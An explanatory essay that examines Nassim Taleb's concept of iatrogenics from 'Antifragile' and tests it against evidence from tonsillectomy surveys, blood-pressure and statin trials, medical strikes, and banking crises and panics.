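# Iatrogenics in Nassim Taleb's "Antifragile": when intervention does more harm than good

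## What does Taleb mean by iatrogenics?

Iatrogenics is net harm from an intervention meant to help. The word comes from medicine, where doctors and their critics had used closely related words for decades before Nassim Nicholas Taleb took it up in *Antifragile: Things That Gain from Disorder* (2012). Taleb is a former derivatives trader who writes about risk, best known for *The Black Swan*, a book on rare events that nobody predicts. *Antifragile* is the fourth book in his *Incerto* series on uncertainty. Its seventh chapter, "Naive Intervention", extends the word beyond medicine to harm done by anyone who meddles with a system they do not understand, from overzealous editors to governments.

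Taleb's argument also depends on the terms "fragile" and "antifragile". A thing is fragile if variability and shocks harm it, as a knock harms a wine glass, and antifragile if they help it. A block of metal that is unchanged by the knock is robust. In an extract chosen by Casnocha in *Book Review*, Taleb gives a quick test: whatever has more to gain than to lose from random events is antifragile, and the reverse is fragile. Both labels hold only within some range. Bone strengthens under load and weakens without it, but a fall from a roof still breaks it. Taleb (2018), in *(Anti)Fragility and Convex Responses in Medicine*, later defined an antifragile response mathematically as locally convex, meaning that over some range two unequal doses give a higher average result than two equal doses with the same total.

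Shielding an antifragile system from stress takes away something it uses. A helper who sees only the stress and removes it can do damage without noticing. Taleb calls this habit of intervening without weighing the possible harm "naive interventionism."

### The medical word and Illich's extension of it

In medicine, "iatrogenic" at first described disorders that patients brought on by autosuggestion in response to a doctor's examination, manner or talk, according to a 1974 medical dictionary that the social critic Ivan Illich quotes in a note to *Medical Nemesis*. By the 1970s it covered any adverse condition that resulted from treatment.

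That measures gross harm, whereas Taleb means net harm. A doctor would call hair loss from chemotherapy iatrogenic even when the drug saves the patient's life, but in Taleb's sense that case involves no iatrogenics. Numbers for one kind of harm can't be used for the other, and Taleb is not always careful about this. His remark in *Antifragile* that harm from doctors causes more deaths than any single cancer is about gross harm, since it doesn't account for the people the same doctors saved.

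Illich (1976), in *Medical Nemesis*, derived "iatrogenesis" from the Greek for "physician" and "origin" and used it to indict a whole institution. Illich distinguished three levels:

- Clinical iatrogenesis is the direct kind, in which remedies, physicians or hospitals make people sick. Illich included the harm doctors do when they order procedures to protect themselves from lawsuits.
- Social iatrogenesis, as a later chapter of *Medical Nemesis* defines it, is the damage to health that comes from the way a society organizes care. People grow dependent on professionals, tolerate less discomfort and lose the right to look after themselves.
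- Cultural iatrogenesis goes deepest. People lose the ability to face pain, weakness and death in their own way, because they have come to expect someone to manage these things for them.

Taleb was not the first to apply the word outside medicine. Illich had already drawn parallels with other fields, arguing that cities built around cars devalue feet and that schools devalue the self-taught. Cultural iatrogenesis is also very close to Taleb's central worry that help can destroy the capacity to cope.

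Taleb mainly adds a way to tell which interventions do more harm than good. Illich thought the harm was built into professional medicine and that only political action to limit the profession could reverse it. He also held that medical treatment had never contributed significantly to rising life expectancy, a sweeping claim that Taleb's argument does not depend on. For Taleb, the harm depends on how a particular system responds to a particular dose, so the same treatment can do more good than harm in one case and more harm than good in another. This means the idea can be applied to single decisions and tested, and Taleb's example in chapter 7 is a good place to begin.

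### A thousand children and their tonsils

The study comes from the American Child Health Association's *Physical Defects* (1934), a survey of New York schoolchildren paid for by the Metropolitan Life Insurance Company. Harry Bakwin, a pediatrician at New York University, made it famous in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1945. Of 1,000 eleven-year-olds, 611 had already lost their tonsils. Doctors examined the other 389 and recommended the operation for some of them. A second group then examined the children the first had passed as healthy, and a third examined those the second had passed. None of the doctors knew the earlier verdicts.

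The middle columns below give Bakwin's counts as they appear in the Universität Hamburg's *"Ärztliche Kunst" oder Evidenz-basierte Entscheidungen*. The figure of 52 sometimes given for the last round must be a slip, since it would leave 64 children and every account has 65. The last column, added for comparison, is a calculation that assumes about 43% of the 389 children needed surgery, doctors correctly judged nine in ten of those who needed it and nine in ten of those who didn't, and their mistakes were independent from round to round.

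| Round | Children examined | Recommended for surgery | Share | Share if doctors were 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 389 | 174 | 45% | 45% |
| Second | 215 | 99 | 46% | 16% |
| Third | 116 | 51 | 44% | 11% |

The share of children recommended for surgery hardly changed between rounds, whereas accurate doctors would have found most of the sick children in the first round and few in the second. Choosing 45% of the children at random in each round would have produced nearly the same results. Earlier doctors had also already selected 611 children for surgery, presumably including many of the most obvious cases.

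The natural conclusion from the constant share of children recommended for surgery is that a recommendation carried little information about the child. But the share would also stay constant if doctors picked the worst-looking 45% of each group, even if they ranked the tonsils perfectly. To rule this out, someone would have had to re-examine the children recommended for surgery as well as those passed over. Time, covering Bakwin's article, reported that the association found "little rhyme or reason" in the decisions, which points to the first explanation. Either way, a recommendation did not mean that the child had crossed a fixed threshold of need.

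None of this shows that tonsillectomy does more harm than good, because the study did not track how the children fared with or without their tonsils. Bakwin did blame the operation for cases of pneumonia and polio and for 80 anesthetic deaths a year, but those harms would have to be weighed against its benefits.

A good trial of whether tonsillectomy helps came only fifty years later. Paradise and colleagues (1984), in *Efficacy of tonsillectomy for recurrent throat infection in severely affected children*, studied 187 children, assigning 91 at random to surgery or no surgery and letting the parents of the other 96 choose. Each child had to have documented throat infections, with at least seven in the past year, five in each of two years, or three in each of three years. Windfuhr (2016), in *Indications for tonsillectomy stratified by the level of evidence*, ranks this among the most significant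 trials to show that the operation works in severely affected children. The gain is small, on average about one fewer sore throat per year in the period after surgery. In 2002 the same Pittsburgh group judged the benefit too modest to justify the risks and cost for children with milder histories.

The demand for documentation matters more than it may seem. In 1978 the group had reported on 65 children whose histories sounded bad enough for surgery but lacked records. Over the next year, only 11 of them had infections as often and as badly as their histories suggested. Of the other 54, 43 had at most two episodes, and most of those episodes were mild. A doctor who had operated on all 65 would have seen most of them improve and would probably have credited the surgery.

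Tonsillectomy practice has changed a great deal since Bakwin. In the 1930s the procedure made up a third of all operations in the United States, according to *Considerations in Surgical Management of Pediatric Obstructive Sleep Apnea*, and surgeons had offered it for complaints as remote as anorexia and bed-wetting. They now operate mainly for infections that meet the 1984 standard and for disturbed breathing during sleep. For sore throats that don't meet that standard, guidance is to leave the tonsils in place. The older practice has not quite ended. *Tonsillectomy among children with low baseline acute throat infection consultation rates* (Koshy, Watt and colleagues, 2015) identified 450 British children who had the operation in 2001 after three or fewer consultations for throat infection in three years, though some may have had it for other reasons. Windfuhr still wants longer randomized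 trials that account for spontaneous recovery.

Tonsillectomy is a fair example of iatrogenics only for some children. It probably exposed most of the children in the 1934 survey to risk with little benefit, but it is a reasonable treatment for a child with seven documented infections a year.

### Why Taleb expects too much intervention

Mistakes alone would not support Taleb's conclusion, since doctors could err by doing too little as often as by doing too much. Taleb also has to explain why they err more often by doing too much, and he gives several reasons.

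The benefit of intervening tends to come soon and be easy to see, while the harm comes later and is scattered among many people. If Bakwin was right about the 80 anesthetic deaths, they were spread over so many operations that a surgeon could work for years without seeing one, even as grateful parents came in every week.

People also intervene because they get credit for it. "It's much easier to sell 'Look what I did for you,'" Taleb writes, than to sell harm avoided. In the book's example, a surgeon who declines to operate on a bad back, giving it a chance to heal, gets no particular thanks when the patient recovers. A surgeon who operates gets thanks and a fee, even though surgery puts the patient at risk. Taleb says he searched history for people who became heroes for what they did not do and found hardly any. The surgeon who operates also bears little of the harm if things go wrong, which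 Taleb calls a lack of skin in the game. Farnam Street, a website that has popularized the idea, adds that people struggle to think in systems.

Money is probably the weakest part of this explanation, at least for tonsillectomies. Illich pointed out that the New York examinations took place at a free clinic, so fees could not explain the result. He instead blamed doctors' rule of thumb that, when in doubt, it is safer to diagnose illness than health. A missed disease may later embarrass the doctor, but an unnecessary operation on a healthy child rarely does. This fits Taleb's point about credit without assuming that doctors are greedy. It also suggests that paying doctors differently would not solve the problem by itself.

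Taleb also concludes from the study that access to data increases intervention. The arithmetic supports a version of this claim. If each examination has a 45% chance of ending in a recommendation regardless of the child's condition, the chance of going through three without a recommendation is 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55, or about 17%, which matches the 65 of 389 children in the study. After ten examinations, only about one child in 400 would have no recommendation. Frequent examinations, a noisy test and a readiness to act are enough to get almost anybody treated. Taleb then jokes that a personal doctor is a legal way to kill someone, since a doctor on salary must find something to do. His evidence is the case of Michael Jackson and the observation that the very rich die as readily as other people, which is weak support. The rich may get too much treatment, but testing this would require comparing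 their death rates with those of similar people who see doctors less.

These are all reasons to expect a bias, but they don't establish how large it is. There are also pressures against intervening. Windfuhr notes that German health insurers cite a lack of evidence to justify withholding payment, and an official who ignores a visible emergency will be criticized. The extent of over-intervention has to be assessed separately in each field.

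### Where Taleb wants more intervention

Taleb anticipated being misread as an opponent of all intervention. In a passage of chapter 7 headed "Non-Naive Interventionism", he writes that his argument "is not against the notion of intervention" and complains that people do too little where action is necessary. In medicine, he thinks, people over-treat when the benefit is small and the risk large, and under-treat emergencies. He favors "staunch intervention" to protect the environment and to limit the distortions that large corporations cause. He says that limits on size, concentration and speed generally reduce the risk of rare disasters. Josh Blackman, a law professor who quotes the passage at length, had often wondered whether Taleb's outlook was libertarian or Burkean. Taleb describes it as risk management, unattached to any party.

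Taleb's suggestion that such limits "may be devoid of iatrogenics" is too generous. A cap on the size of a firm can deprive customers of whatever the larger firm did more cheaply, and a speed limit makes drivers' trips longer. By Taleb's own definition, somebody has to weigh these losses against the benefits, which may well be greater.

Taleb supports some interventions, such as highway speed limits, because the risk of an accident rises more than in proportion to speed and people have no inborn feel for this. This fits the physics of a crash, since a car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed and is about 70% higher at 130 km/h than at 100 km/h. A reckless driver also endangers others, who did not choose the risk and can do little about it.

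Taleb takes a different view of street signs in towns, arguing that they make drivers placid and that a driver who feels some danger pays attention. His evidence is Drachten, a Dutch town that he says became safer after taking down all its street signs. A before-and-after comparison of one town cannot separate the effect of removing signs from the effects of other changes, and a good deal else changed in Drachten. At the Laweiplein, its best-known junction, the town replaced traffic lights with a roundabout in a redesigned square, and roundabouts slow traffic whatever drivers feel about signs. The case is decent evidence that a town can remove controls and rebuild a junction without disaster, but weak evidence that a sense of danger made the town safer. Taleb also remarks that fewer pedestrians die jaywalking than at regulated crossings, which is even weaker evidence unless one knows how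 many people cross each way.

Taleb does warn against treating Drachten as a case for abolishing rules, and says that highway speed follows a different dynamic. This is plausible, since someone driving slowly through a town square can see a cyclist, brake and learn from the fright, while a driver at highway speed may have no time to correct a mistake and may not survive to learn from it. But this explains the difference only after the fact. Taleb says non-naive interventionism consists mostly of having "a systematic protocol" for when to step in and when to leave a system alone, and chapter 7 does not supply one. He comes closest in chapter 21, where he asks how sick a patient should be before treatment is worth the risk.

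## When does treatment do more harm than good?

In chapter 21, Taleb argues that treatment is most likely to do net harm when the patient is only mildly ill. His argument relies on mathematics about averages, which chapter 19 introduces with an example about a grandmother.

Taleb (2011), in *Antifragility*, uses the example of a grandmother who spends two hours at an average temperature of 70°F (21°C) to explain why her health is fragile. She is comfortable if the room stays at 70°F, but she probably dies if it is 0°F for the first hour and 140°F for the second. Her health at the average temperature is therefore a poor guide to her average health across the temperatures she experiences.

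### The mathematics of uneven doses

Suppose her health scores 100 at 70°F and 0 at either extreme. Two hours at 70°F give an average score of 100, and an hour at each extreme gives an average of 0, so her response to temperature is concave over this range. The Danish mathematician Johan Jensen published the general rule in 1906. If X is a quantity that varies, f(X) is the response to it and E means the average, then Jensen's inequality is

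E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X]) when f is convex,

and the sign turns round when f is concave. Taleb's example of a convex response is a die that pays the square of the number it shows. The average roll is 3.5, and 3.5 squared is 12.25, but the average payout is about 15.17. The player gains from the unevenness of the rolls.

Taleb and West (2023), in *Working With Convex Responses*, turn this into a test. Take a dose x, move it up and down by the same amount λ, and compare the average of the two results with the result at x:

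F = [f(x + λ) + f(x − λ)]/2 − f(x)

For the grandmother, x and λ are both 70, so F is (0 + 0)/2 − 100, or −100. When f measures something good, variation does harm if F is negative and helps if F is positive. When f measures something bad, such as the size of a tumor, the opposite is true.

For small λ, F is about (λ²/2)f″(x), where f″ is the rate at which the slope of the curve changes. The slope itself drops out, because what the larger dose adds along a straight line the smaller dose takes away. Only the bend remains, and its effect grows with the square of the swing, so doubling λ makes F about four times as large. (Taleb and West print a minus sign in front of this approximation, which contradicts their own definition of F.)

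A drug's effect can be convex at one dose and concave at another. Pharmacologists often describe the effect with an S-shaped curve called the Hill function, a simple case of which is f(x) = 100x²/(100 + x²). On this curve, two doses of 4 units have an average effect of 13.8, whereas 8 units followed by nothing averages 19.5. At higher doses, equal doses work better, with two doses of 15 averaging 69.2 and 20 followed by 10 averaging 65. The curve changes from convex to concave at about 5.8 units. Taleb and West cite an experiment in which weekly doses of a targeted drug shrank tumors more than daily doses with the same total. Convexity is therefore not a reason to avoid treatment in general, and is sometimes a reason to give bigger doses less often.

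### Fragility and mistakes

Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, connect the shape of a response to the risk of disaster. They choose a threshold, such as the point at which a cup breaks or a bank fails, and add up the losses beyond it, weighting each by its probability. The faster this total grows when the spread of bad outcomes widens slightly, the more fragile the cup or bank is. They prove that, for a threshold far enough out, a response that is concave on the bad side and roughly straight elsewhere makes the outcome more fragile than the shock that caused it.

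The method is useful in practice because one can detect fragility from the curve without knowing how likely the rare shocks are. But someone deciding how much to pay for protection still needs some idea of the probability. For example, a meteorite would break a cup, but a strike is too unlikely to justify buying the cup a shelter.

In *On the Difference Between a Large Stone and a Thousand Pebbles*, which became chapter 18 of the book, Taleb (2012) retells a story about a king who swore to crush his son with a large stone. An adviser saved the boy by having the stone broken into pebbles. Taleb argues that fragile things have this concave response because small shocks vastly outnumber large ones. The earth has about 8,000 tiny earthquakes a day, and if each did its proportionate share of the damage of a great one, no house would be standing.

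This argument is convincing for houses and cups, but less so for things that wear out. Brake pads lose material roughly in proportion to use, yet many remain in working order. Some drugs likewise do damage that builds up with the total amount taken, so splitting a dose into smaller ones doesn't always help.

Mistakes affect the average result like any other variation, which is what Taleb means by "convexity to error". If a doctor aims for dose x but gives too much half the time and too little the other half, the errors may average zero, but the average result changes by F. Where the response is concave, F is negative and patients do worse on average. Even a perfectly measured dose varies in effect, because some patients' kidneys clear a drug faster than others'.

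Errors in a model do the same damage. *Where Most Economic Models Fragilize and Blow People Up*, a technical appendix to *Antifragile*, gives the example of a government that expects 9% unemployment and therefore a deficit of 200 billion. At 8% the deficit would be 75 billion, and at 10% it would be 550 billion. If 8% and 10% are equally likely, the forecast is right about average unemployment, but the average deficit is 312.5 billion. The government underestimates it by 112.5 billion because it calculated the deficit from average unemployment, and the deficit grows faster as unemployment rises.

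When the response to a treatment is concave, error makes the result worse than predicted, but not necessarily worse than doing nothing. A treatment with a large average benefit can still do more good than harm despite a good deal of error.

### Why mild cases are different

Taleb argues that the benefit of a treatment rises faster and faster as the patient's illness becomes more severe, while its side effects stay roughly constant because they depend on the drug and everyone takes the same drug. In his simplified blood-pressure case, about 5% of patients with mildly raised pressure benefit from treatment, compared with 26% of those with high pressure and 72% of those with severely high pressure. If, hypothetically, 6% of every group suffered a harm as bad as the benefit is good, treatment would do more harm than good in the mild group but not in the other two.

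| Blood pressure | Helped per 1,000 | Harmed per 1,000 | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly raised | 50 | 60 | −10 |
| High | 260 | 60 | +200 |
| Severe | 720 | 60 | +660 |

The drug's benefits and harms balance at the severity where 6% of patients benefit, slightly above that of the mild group. Below that severity, the drug is iatrogenic in Taleb's sense, even though it helps one patient in twenty.

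This result requires only that benefit rises while harm stays constant, so the benefit need not be convex. If it rose in a straight line, it would still cross the level of harm at some point, and patients below that point would be better off without treatment.

Because benefit rises convexly with severity, extrapolating from severe cases overstates the benefit to mild ones. Suppose a doctor knows only that 72% of severe cases benefit. If the three groups are numbered 1 to 3 by severity, a straight line from zero would suggest that 24% of mild cases benefit, for a net gain of 180 per 1,000. The true figure in the example is a net loss of 10. This is why Taleb and West call it fallacious to apply a policy derived from acute conditions to milder ones. A trial that mixed the three groups equally would also mislead, because its average benefit of 34% is well above the middle group's and nearly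 seven times the mild group's.

Tail risk also weighs against treating mild cases. The patient can gain only a little, while the worst side effect may be one that nobody has seen yet. A trial that gives a drug to 3,000 people has about a 74% chance of missing a side effect that affects one in 10,000. If three million people with a mild condition then take the drug, about 300 of them will have that side effect.

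But illnesses also carry a risk of rare, very large losses. For someone with mildly raised blood pressure, that loss may be a stroke that the drug would have prevented. Tail risk counts against treatment only if the drug's is worse than the disease's. Taleb would put the burden of proof on the drug, which is reasonable when doctors know little, but they now know a good deal about blood pressure.

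### What the blood-pressure trials found

Taleb cites a 2012 review by Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence. Diao, Wright and colleagues (2013), in *Pharmacotherapy for mild hypertension*, looked for trials in people with no cardiovascular disease and a systolic pressure (the higher number in a reading) of 140 to 159 mmHg, a diastolic pressure (the lower number) of 90 to 99, or both. They could use only four trials, with 8,912 participants. After four to five years, the death rate on the drugs was 0.85 times the rate on placebo (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.15). The ratio was 0.51 for strokes (0.24 to 1.08) and 0.97 for all cardiovascular events (0.72 to 1.32).

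The reviewers correctly concluded that trials had not shown a benefit, but the trials did not rule one out either. The results are compatible with anything from 37% fewer deaths to 15% more, and the best estimate is that the drugs halved strokes. The evidence on side effects is much stronger. The drugs led an extra 9% of patients to stop treatment. That is a real harm, though giving up a pill because of dizziness is far less serious than having a stroke.

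*Pharmacological blood pressure lowering for primary and secondary prevention of cardiovascular disease* (Adler, Agodoa and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2021) pooled individual records for 344,716 people from 48 trials, on behalf of the Blood Pressure Lowering Treatment Trialists' Collaboration. Lowering systolic pressure by 5 mmHg reduced major cardiovascular events by about 10%. The researchers sorted participants into seven bands by starting systolic pressure, from below 120 mmHg to 170 and above, and found no reliable evidence that the percentage reduction differed between bands.

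A constant relative benefit is compatible with Taleb's argument because it still gives sicker people a larger absolute benefit. If a drug prevents 10% of events, it spares 5 people in 1,000 when their risk is 5% and 30 in 1,000 when their risk is 30%. If the drug prevents a proportion r of events and causes an equally bad harm with probability h, treatment is worthwhile when the patient's risk is greater than h/r. With r at 10% and h at 0.5%, the break-even risk is 5%.

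The trials support Taleb's claim that sicker patients gain more. They give less support to the claim that the gain accelerates, because when treatment cuts risk by a constant percentage, the benefit rises only in proportion to risk. The benefit could still accelerate as blood pressure rises, if each further increase in pressure adds more risk than the last.

Blood pressure is also a poor measure of severity. Participants with previous cardiovascular disease had a lower average systolic pressure than the others (146 against 157 mmHg), but in the comparison groups they had more events (39.7 against 31.9 per 1,000 people a year). Adler and colleagues estimated that a 5 mmHg drop reduces events by 11% in people with previous disease and by 9% in the others. At those rates, treatment would prevent about 4.4 and 2.9 events per 1,000 people a year, so the group with lower pressure would gain more.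 Adler and colleagues therefore want doctors to base treatment decisions on overall cardiovascular risk instead of fixed pressure thresholds.

Taleb's percentages also can't be a patient's odds of benefiting over a few years. Only 12.3% of the trial participants had a major event during a median follow-up of about four years, so no drug could have prevented events in 26% of them, let alone 72%.

Evidence is still missing for low-risk patients, where Taleb's argument would matter most. The 2025 guideline from the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology extended drug treatment to some people with a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 7.5% or less. *Advancing Risk-Based Approaches in Blood Pressure Management*, a commentary on the guideline, points out that the lowest-risk group in the supporting studies had a ten-year risk of about 10%. Below that, doctors are assuming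 that the same relative benefit holds, so the guideline gives the recommendation a weak grade. This is extrapolation from sicker to healthier patients, as Taleb fears, though the difference between the groups is much smaller than that between severe and mild cases.

Taleb's assumption of constant harm has less support. *Benefits and harms of antihypertensive treatment*, a 2026 study, combined effect estimates from earlier research with the health records of 5.5 million people. The cardiovascular events that treatment prevented outnumbered the falls and fainting it caused, but were outnumbered by the episodes of low blood pressure and low potassium it caused. Both gaps were wider among people who were older, frail or already had cardiovascular disease, so harm must have risen along with benefit.

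That weakens the case for a single break-even severity. If harm rose in proportion to benefit, a drug would be either good or bad for everybody. In practice, whether treatment is worthwhile depends on how much one minds each kind of harm, since a low potassium reading is usually much less serious than a heart attack. The study's totals also changed with the choice of effect estimates.

### Statins for people at low risk

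Taleb similarly argues that statins, which lower LDL cholesterol, help the very ill but that this benefit does not extend to milder cases. In 2012, the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration, which pools individual records from the large statin trials, analysed data on low-risk people. Among those with a five-year risk below 10% of a heart attack, a stroke or a procedure to reopen an artery, each 1 mmol/L reduction in LDL cholesterol prevented about 11 such events per 1,000 people over five years. The relative reduction in risk was at least as large as in people at high risk.

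The best-known side effect is muscle pain. In 2022 the group reported that 27.1% of people on statins had muscle pain or weakness during the trials, compared with 26.6% of people on placebo. Most of the excess came in the first year, when it was about 11 per 1,000 people. Among low-risk people, the number of serious events that statins prevent over five years is roughly equal to the number of people who get muscle symptoms from them in the first year, and those symptoms are usually mild. In 2024 the group found that low or moderate doses raised new diagnoses of diabetes by about a tenth and high doses by about a third, mostly among people already close to the diagnostic threshold, so here too the harm varied widely between patients. A further analysis in 2026 found little evidence in the trials that statins cause most of the other side effects listed on their labels.

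Some of these trials dropped people who did badly on the drug during a preliminary test period, so they may understate how often patients tolerate statins poorly. Even so, the evidence is against Taleb for people at moderately low risk. His argument is stronger for people at lower risk. At a five-year risk of 2%, a drug that prevents a fifth of events would spare only 4 people in 1,000 an event over that period, and many people might reasonably decide this isn't worth taking a daily pill.

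### When doctors and nurses strike

Doctors' strikes are a rougher test, because they withdraw care from many people at once. Taleb cites five in which deaths did not rise. Hospitals generally cancelled planned operations and kept emergency care going, so the patients who went without were mostly those who could wait. This fits the idea that much routine treatment goes to patients near the break-even severity, where its benefits and harms are about equal.

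This evidence is thin, though, because it covers only five strikes, the longest of which lasted about four months. Postponing operations prevents surgical deaths during a strike, but a patient whose tumor isn't removed may die two years later, after researchers have stopped counting deaths. Deaths are also a crude measure of benefit, since a hip replacement relieves pain but rarely saves a life.

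Taleb acknowledges a contrary result for nurses. Jonathan Gruber and Samuel Kleiner studied nurses' strikes in New York State and found that among patients admitted during a strike, deaths in hospital rose by nearly a fifth and readmissions within 30 days by about 6%. These patients were no less ill than usual, and the hospitals treated them about as intensively, which suggests that worse care caused the increases. The two results are consistent if sicker patients benefit more from care. A doctors' strike mostly delays treatment for people well enough to stay at home, whereas a nurses' strike affects people already sick enough to be in hospital.

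## Does the argument carry over to economies and states?

Taleb worries mainly about side effects in medicine, but in economics and politics he worries more about the calm that intervention produces. He and the political economist Mark Blyth explained why in *The Black Swan of Cairo*, which Foreign Affairs published in 2011 during the Arab uprisings. Farnam Street's *Suppressing Volatility* calls the policies they describe "the ultimate example of iatrogenics."

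The process begins when a government or central bank, usually meaning well, suppresses small fluctuations, for example by rescuing weak firms or silencing protest. Risks then build up unseen, because the small failures that would have exposed them no longer happen. People mistake the calm for safety and come to rely on it. Taleb calls this mistake the turkey problem, after a turkey that trusts the farmer more with every meal until it is killed for Thanksgiving. Eventually a shock arrives that nobody can suppress, and much of the system fails at once.

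In a 2014 interview with Global Observatory, *Risk and Robustness*, Taleb compares this to fighting forest fires. Small fires burn themselves out and do little harm, but if rangers put out every one, the first fire they can't control may destroy the forest. The large fire does more damage than the small ones it replaces, just as a large stone does more damage than its weight in pebbles.

The comparison with forest fires holds only if problems leave something behind that builds up, as dead wood does in a forest. Some problems leave nothing behind once someone deals with them. Taleb also overstates the case in the interview. When asked whether too much volatility becomes dangerous, he replies that it is "the exact opposite", although he writes in *Antifragile* that even antifragile things gain from shocks only up to a point.

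### Catalysts and causes

Taleb and Blyth distinguish the catalyst that sets off a collapse from its cause, the weakness that let the catalyst do so much damage. When a fragile bridge falls, the last truck to cross it is only the catalyst, so it makes more sense to strengthen the bridge than to predict which truck will bring it down. Taleb and Blyth blamed the riots in Tunisia and Egypt on stifling and unpopular dictatorships, rather than on the rising commodity prices that commentators first blamed. They also thought President Obama was wrong to fault the intelligence agencies for not foreseeing Egypt's uprising.

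The distinction is sound. Food prices rose around the world in 2010 and 2011 and most governments survived, so prices alone can't explain why Tunisia's fell. But nobody can calculate how much strain a government will bear, as an engineer can for a bridge. Without an independent measure of weakness, an observer can call any regime fragile after it falls and claim that any survivor hasn't yet met the shock that would topple it.

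Taleb did make one prediction on record, that Syria and Saudi Arabia faced a larger risk of chaos than Italy (*The Black Swan*, 2007). In RealClearMarkets' *Taleb on Living With Black Swans* (2011), he called the Arab uprisings predictable to people who knew the region well. Syria's war began four years after the book appeared, but the Saudi monarchy was still in power in 2025.

This kind of argument is much harder to test than the medical one. In a blood-pressure trial, researchers can measure the dose in milligrams and randomly assign the drug among thousands of comparable patients. Economic stabilization has no such unit, each country has its own history, and nobody can rerun the 2000s with a different central banker. Economists also have no agreed scale of severity on which to look for the point where the benefits of intervening equal the harms. Investors who expect a rescue take more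 risk, so the policy changes the instability it is meant to reduce.

### Greenspan and the business cycle

Taleb's main economic example is Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006. In *Learning to Love Volatility*, an essay reprinted by Farnam Street, Taleb (2012) accuses Greenspan of smoothing out economic fluctuations with cheap money and so causing hidden debt and a property bubble. The Federal Reserve did cut its main interest rate from 6.5% in 2000 to 1% in 2003, and house prices rose steeply until 2006. Taleb preferred the view of Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, that central banks should step in only when an economy is truly sick.

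Taleb blames the 2008 crisis only partly on cheap money. In a draft on its causes, Taleb (2010) puts hidden tail risks first, along with rising debt and complex derivatives. These could also have grown under a less active central bank.

In *Learning from History* (2018), Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer ran the best test of the claim that calm leads to crises. They collected stock prices from 60 countries, going back to 1800 for Britain and the United States, and the dates of 259 banking crises. They measured each year's volatility by how much monthly returns varied, and estimated each country's normal level from past data only, since investors couldn't have known the future. They checked whether volatility above or below this normal level over the previous five years predicted a crisis, allowing for income, inflation, public debt and political institutions.

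With those allowances, unusually low volatility predicted banking crises, but the level of volatility did not. Each percentage point that volatility was below trend, sustained for five years, raised the yearly chance of a crisis by about one percentage point. That is a large effect, since a typical rich country has had a 2.7% chance of a banking crisis per year, or one every 37 years. The effect was weaker when volatility was averaged over ten years, perhaps because people had come to see the calm as normal and stopped adding risk. In recent decades, which have better data, lending and banks' leverage also rose after calm periods.

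This is good evidence that calm encourages risk-taking and that risk-taking leads to crises, but not that policy creates the dangerous calm. Stock markets in the sample were calmest under the gold standard, from 1873 to 1913, when governments hardly regulated finance. Average volatility was highest from 1985 to 2006, which economists call the Great Moderation because output and inflation were steady, and which Taleb treats as deceptively calm. In a 2016 version of the paper, Danielsson and colleagues reported a stronger effect where markets were less regulated. One possible reason is that regulation limits the borrowing that calm encourages, which would be an argument for intervention.

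The economist Hyman Minsky made the underlying point decades before Taleb when he wrote that "stability is destabilizing." He argued that a long calm tempts people to borrow too much, whether or not a central bank produced it. A central bank that stood back would therefore still face the problem. It might do better to make banks hold more capital in good times.

Low volatility is a useful but imprecise warning of financial crises. In *Low risk as a predictor of financial crises*, a 2018 note for the Federal Reserve, Danielsson and colleagues give it a score of 0.76, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. An indicator with roughly that score might give a warning before 70% of crises and also in 30% of other years. If a country has one crisis every 37 years, only about one warning in 16 would be followed by a crisis.

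### Bank panics before central banks

If suppressing small failures causes large ones, a country without a central bank should have many small failures and few large ones. The United States had no central bank from 1836 until the Federal Reserve opened in 1914. Jalil (2015), in *A New History of Banking Panics in the United States, 1825–1929*, searched financial newspapers for clusters of bank runs and closures and counted 7 major panics, all before 1914, and 20 lesser ones. Nearly half of the downturns between 1825 and 1914 included a major panic. After the Civil War, output took two to three times as long to recover from those downturns as from others.

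Small panics did not prevent large ones. Jalil lists local panics in 1896, 1899, 1901, 1903 and 1905, followed by a nationwide panic in 1907. The 1907 panic might have been worse without them, but one would not expect this pattern if small panics worked like small forest fires.

Rescues did not always lead to more trouble later, either. Richardson and Sablik, in *Banking Panics of the Gilded Age*, describe how depositors ran on New York's Metropolitan National Bank in 1884 after hearing a false rumor that its president was speculating with borrowed bank money. The New York Clearing House, an association of banks, audited Metropolitan, announced that it was solvent and lent it $3 million, and the panic subsided. Because the run came from mistaken fear, stopping it left little underlying weakness to build up.

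Richardson and Sablik trace the panic of 1893, when industrial production fell by about 15% and unemployment reached at least 17%, to falling gold reserves and a recession. It started among banks in the interior, far from the New York banks that had received help when bankers contained the panics of 1884 and 1890. Both points weigh against a reply that a defender of Taleb could make, that containing the earlier panics led to the disaster of 1893.

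Creating a central bank did not by itself stop banking panics. Jalil found no drop in their frequency during the Federal Reserve's first 15 years, and the economic historian Elmus Wicker counts four full-scale panics between 1930 and 1933. Runs became rare only after Congress introduced deposit insurance in 1933. The Ayn Rand Institute, which campaigns for free markets, points out in *Banking Panics and the Creation of the Federal Reserve* that Canada had a stable financial system in the late nineteenth century without a central bank.

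The Canadian comparison supports one of Taleb's claims and counts against another. Canadian banks could open branches across the country and spread their risks, while American laws kept most banks small and local. Some of the American fragility therefore came from intervention, as Taleb would expect. But Canada's stable system had a few large banks, and Taleb generally thinks that small, scattered units are safer.

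Taleb and Blyth also argue that the longer a blowup takes to arrive, the more harm it does. The United States had almost no banking panics for about 75 years after 1933, so by this reasoning the crisis of 2008 should have been worse than its predecessors. It was severe, but unemployment peaked at 10%, well below the level after 1893. Large government rescues probably helped limit the damage.

The Week criticized Taleb's economics, arguing that several governments prolonged the Great Depression by letting firms fail. This misses part of his position, since he wants the state to provide "emergency-room surgery" but avoid constant maintenance. However, an emergency is hard to recognize at the time. Many of the Greenspan rate cuts that Taleb complains about came in 2001, during a recession that followed a stock-market crash and in the months around the September 11 attacks, when many economists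 would have said the economy was in trouble.

### Foreign policy

Taleb criticizes American support for the Shah of Iran and for Arab autocracies such as Egypt's, as well as the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Only the support for autocrats involves suppressing volatility. American backing helped the Shah keep Iranian politics quiet until the revolution of 1979. In Iraq, the United States broke up a repressive order without understanding what would follow, which is a more ordinary kind of naive interventionism.

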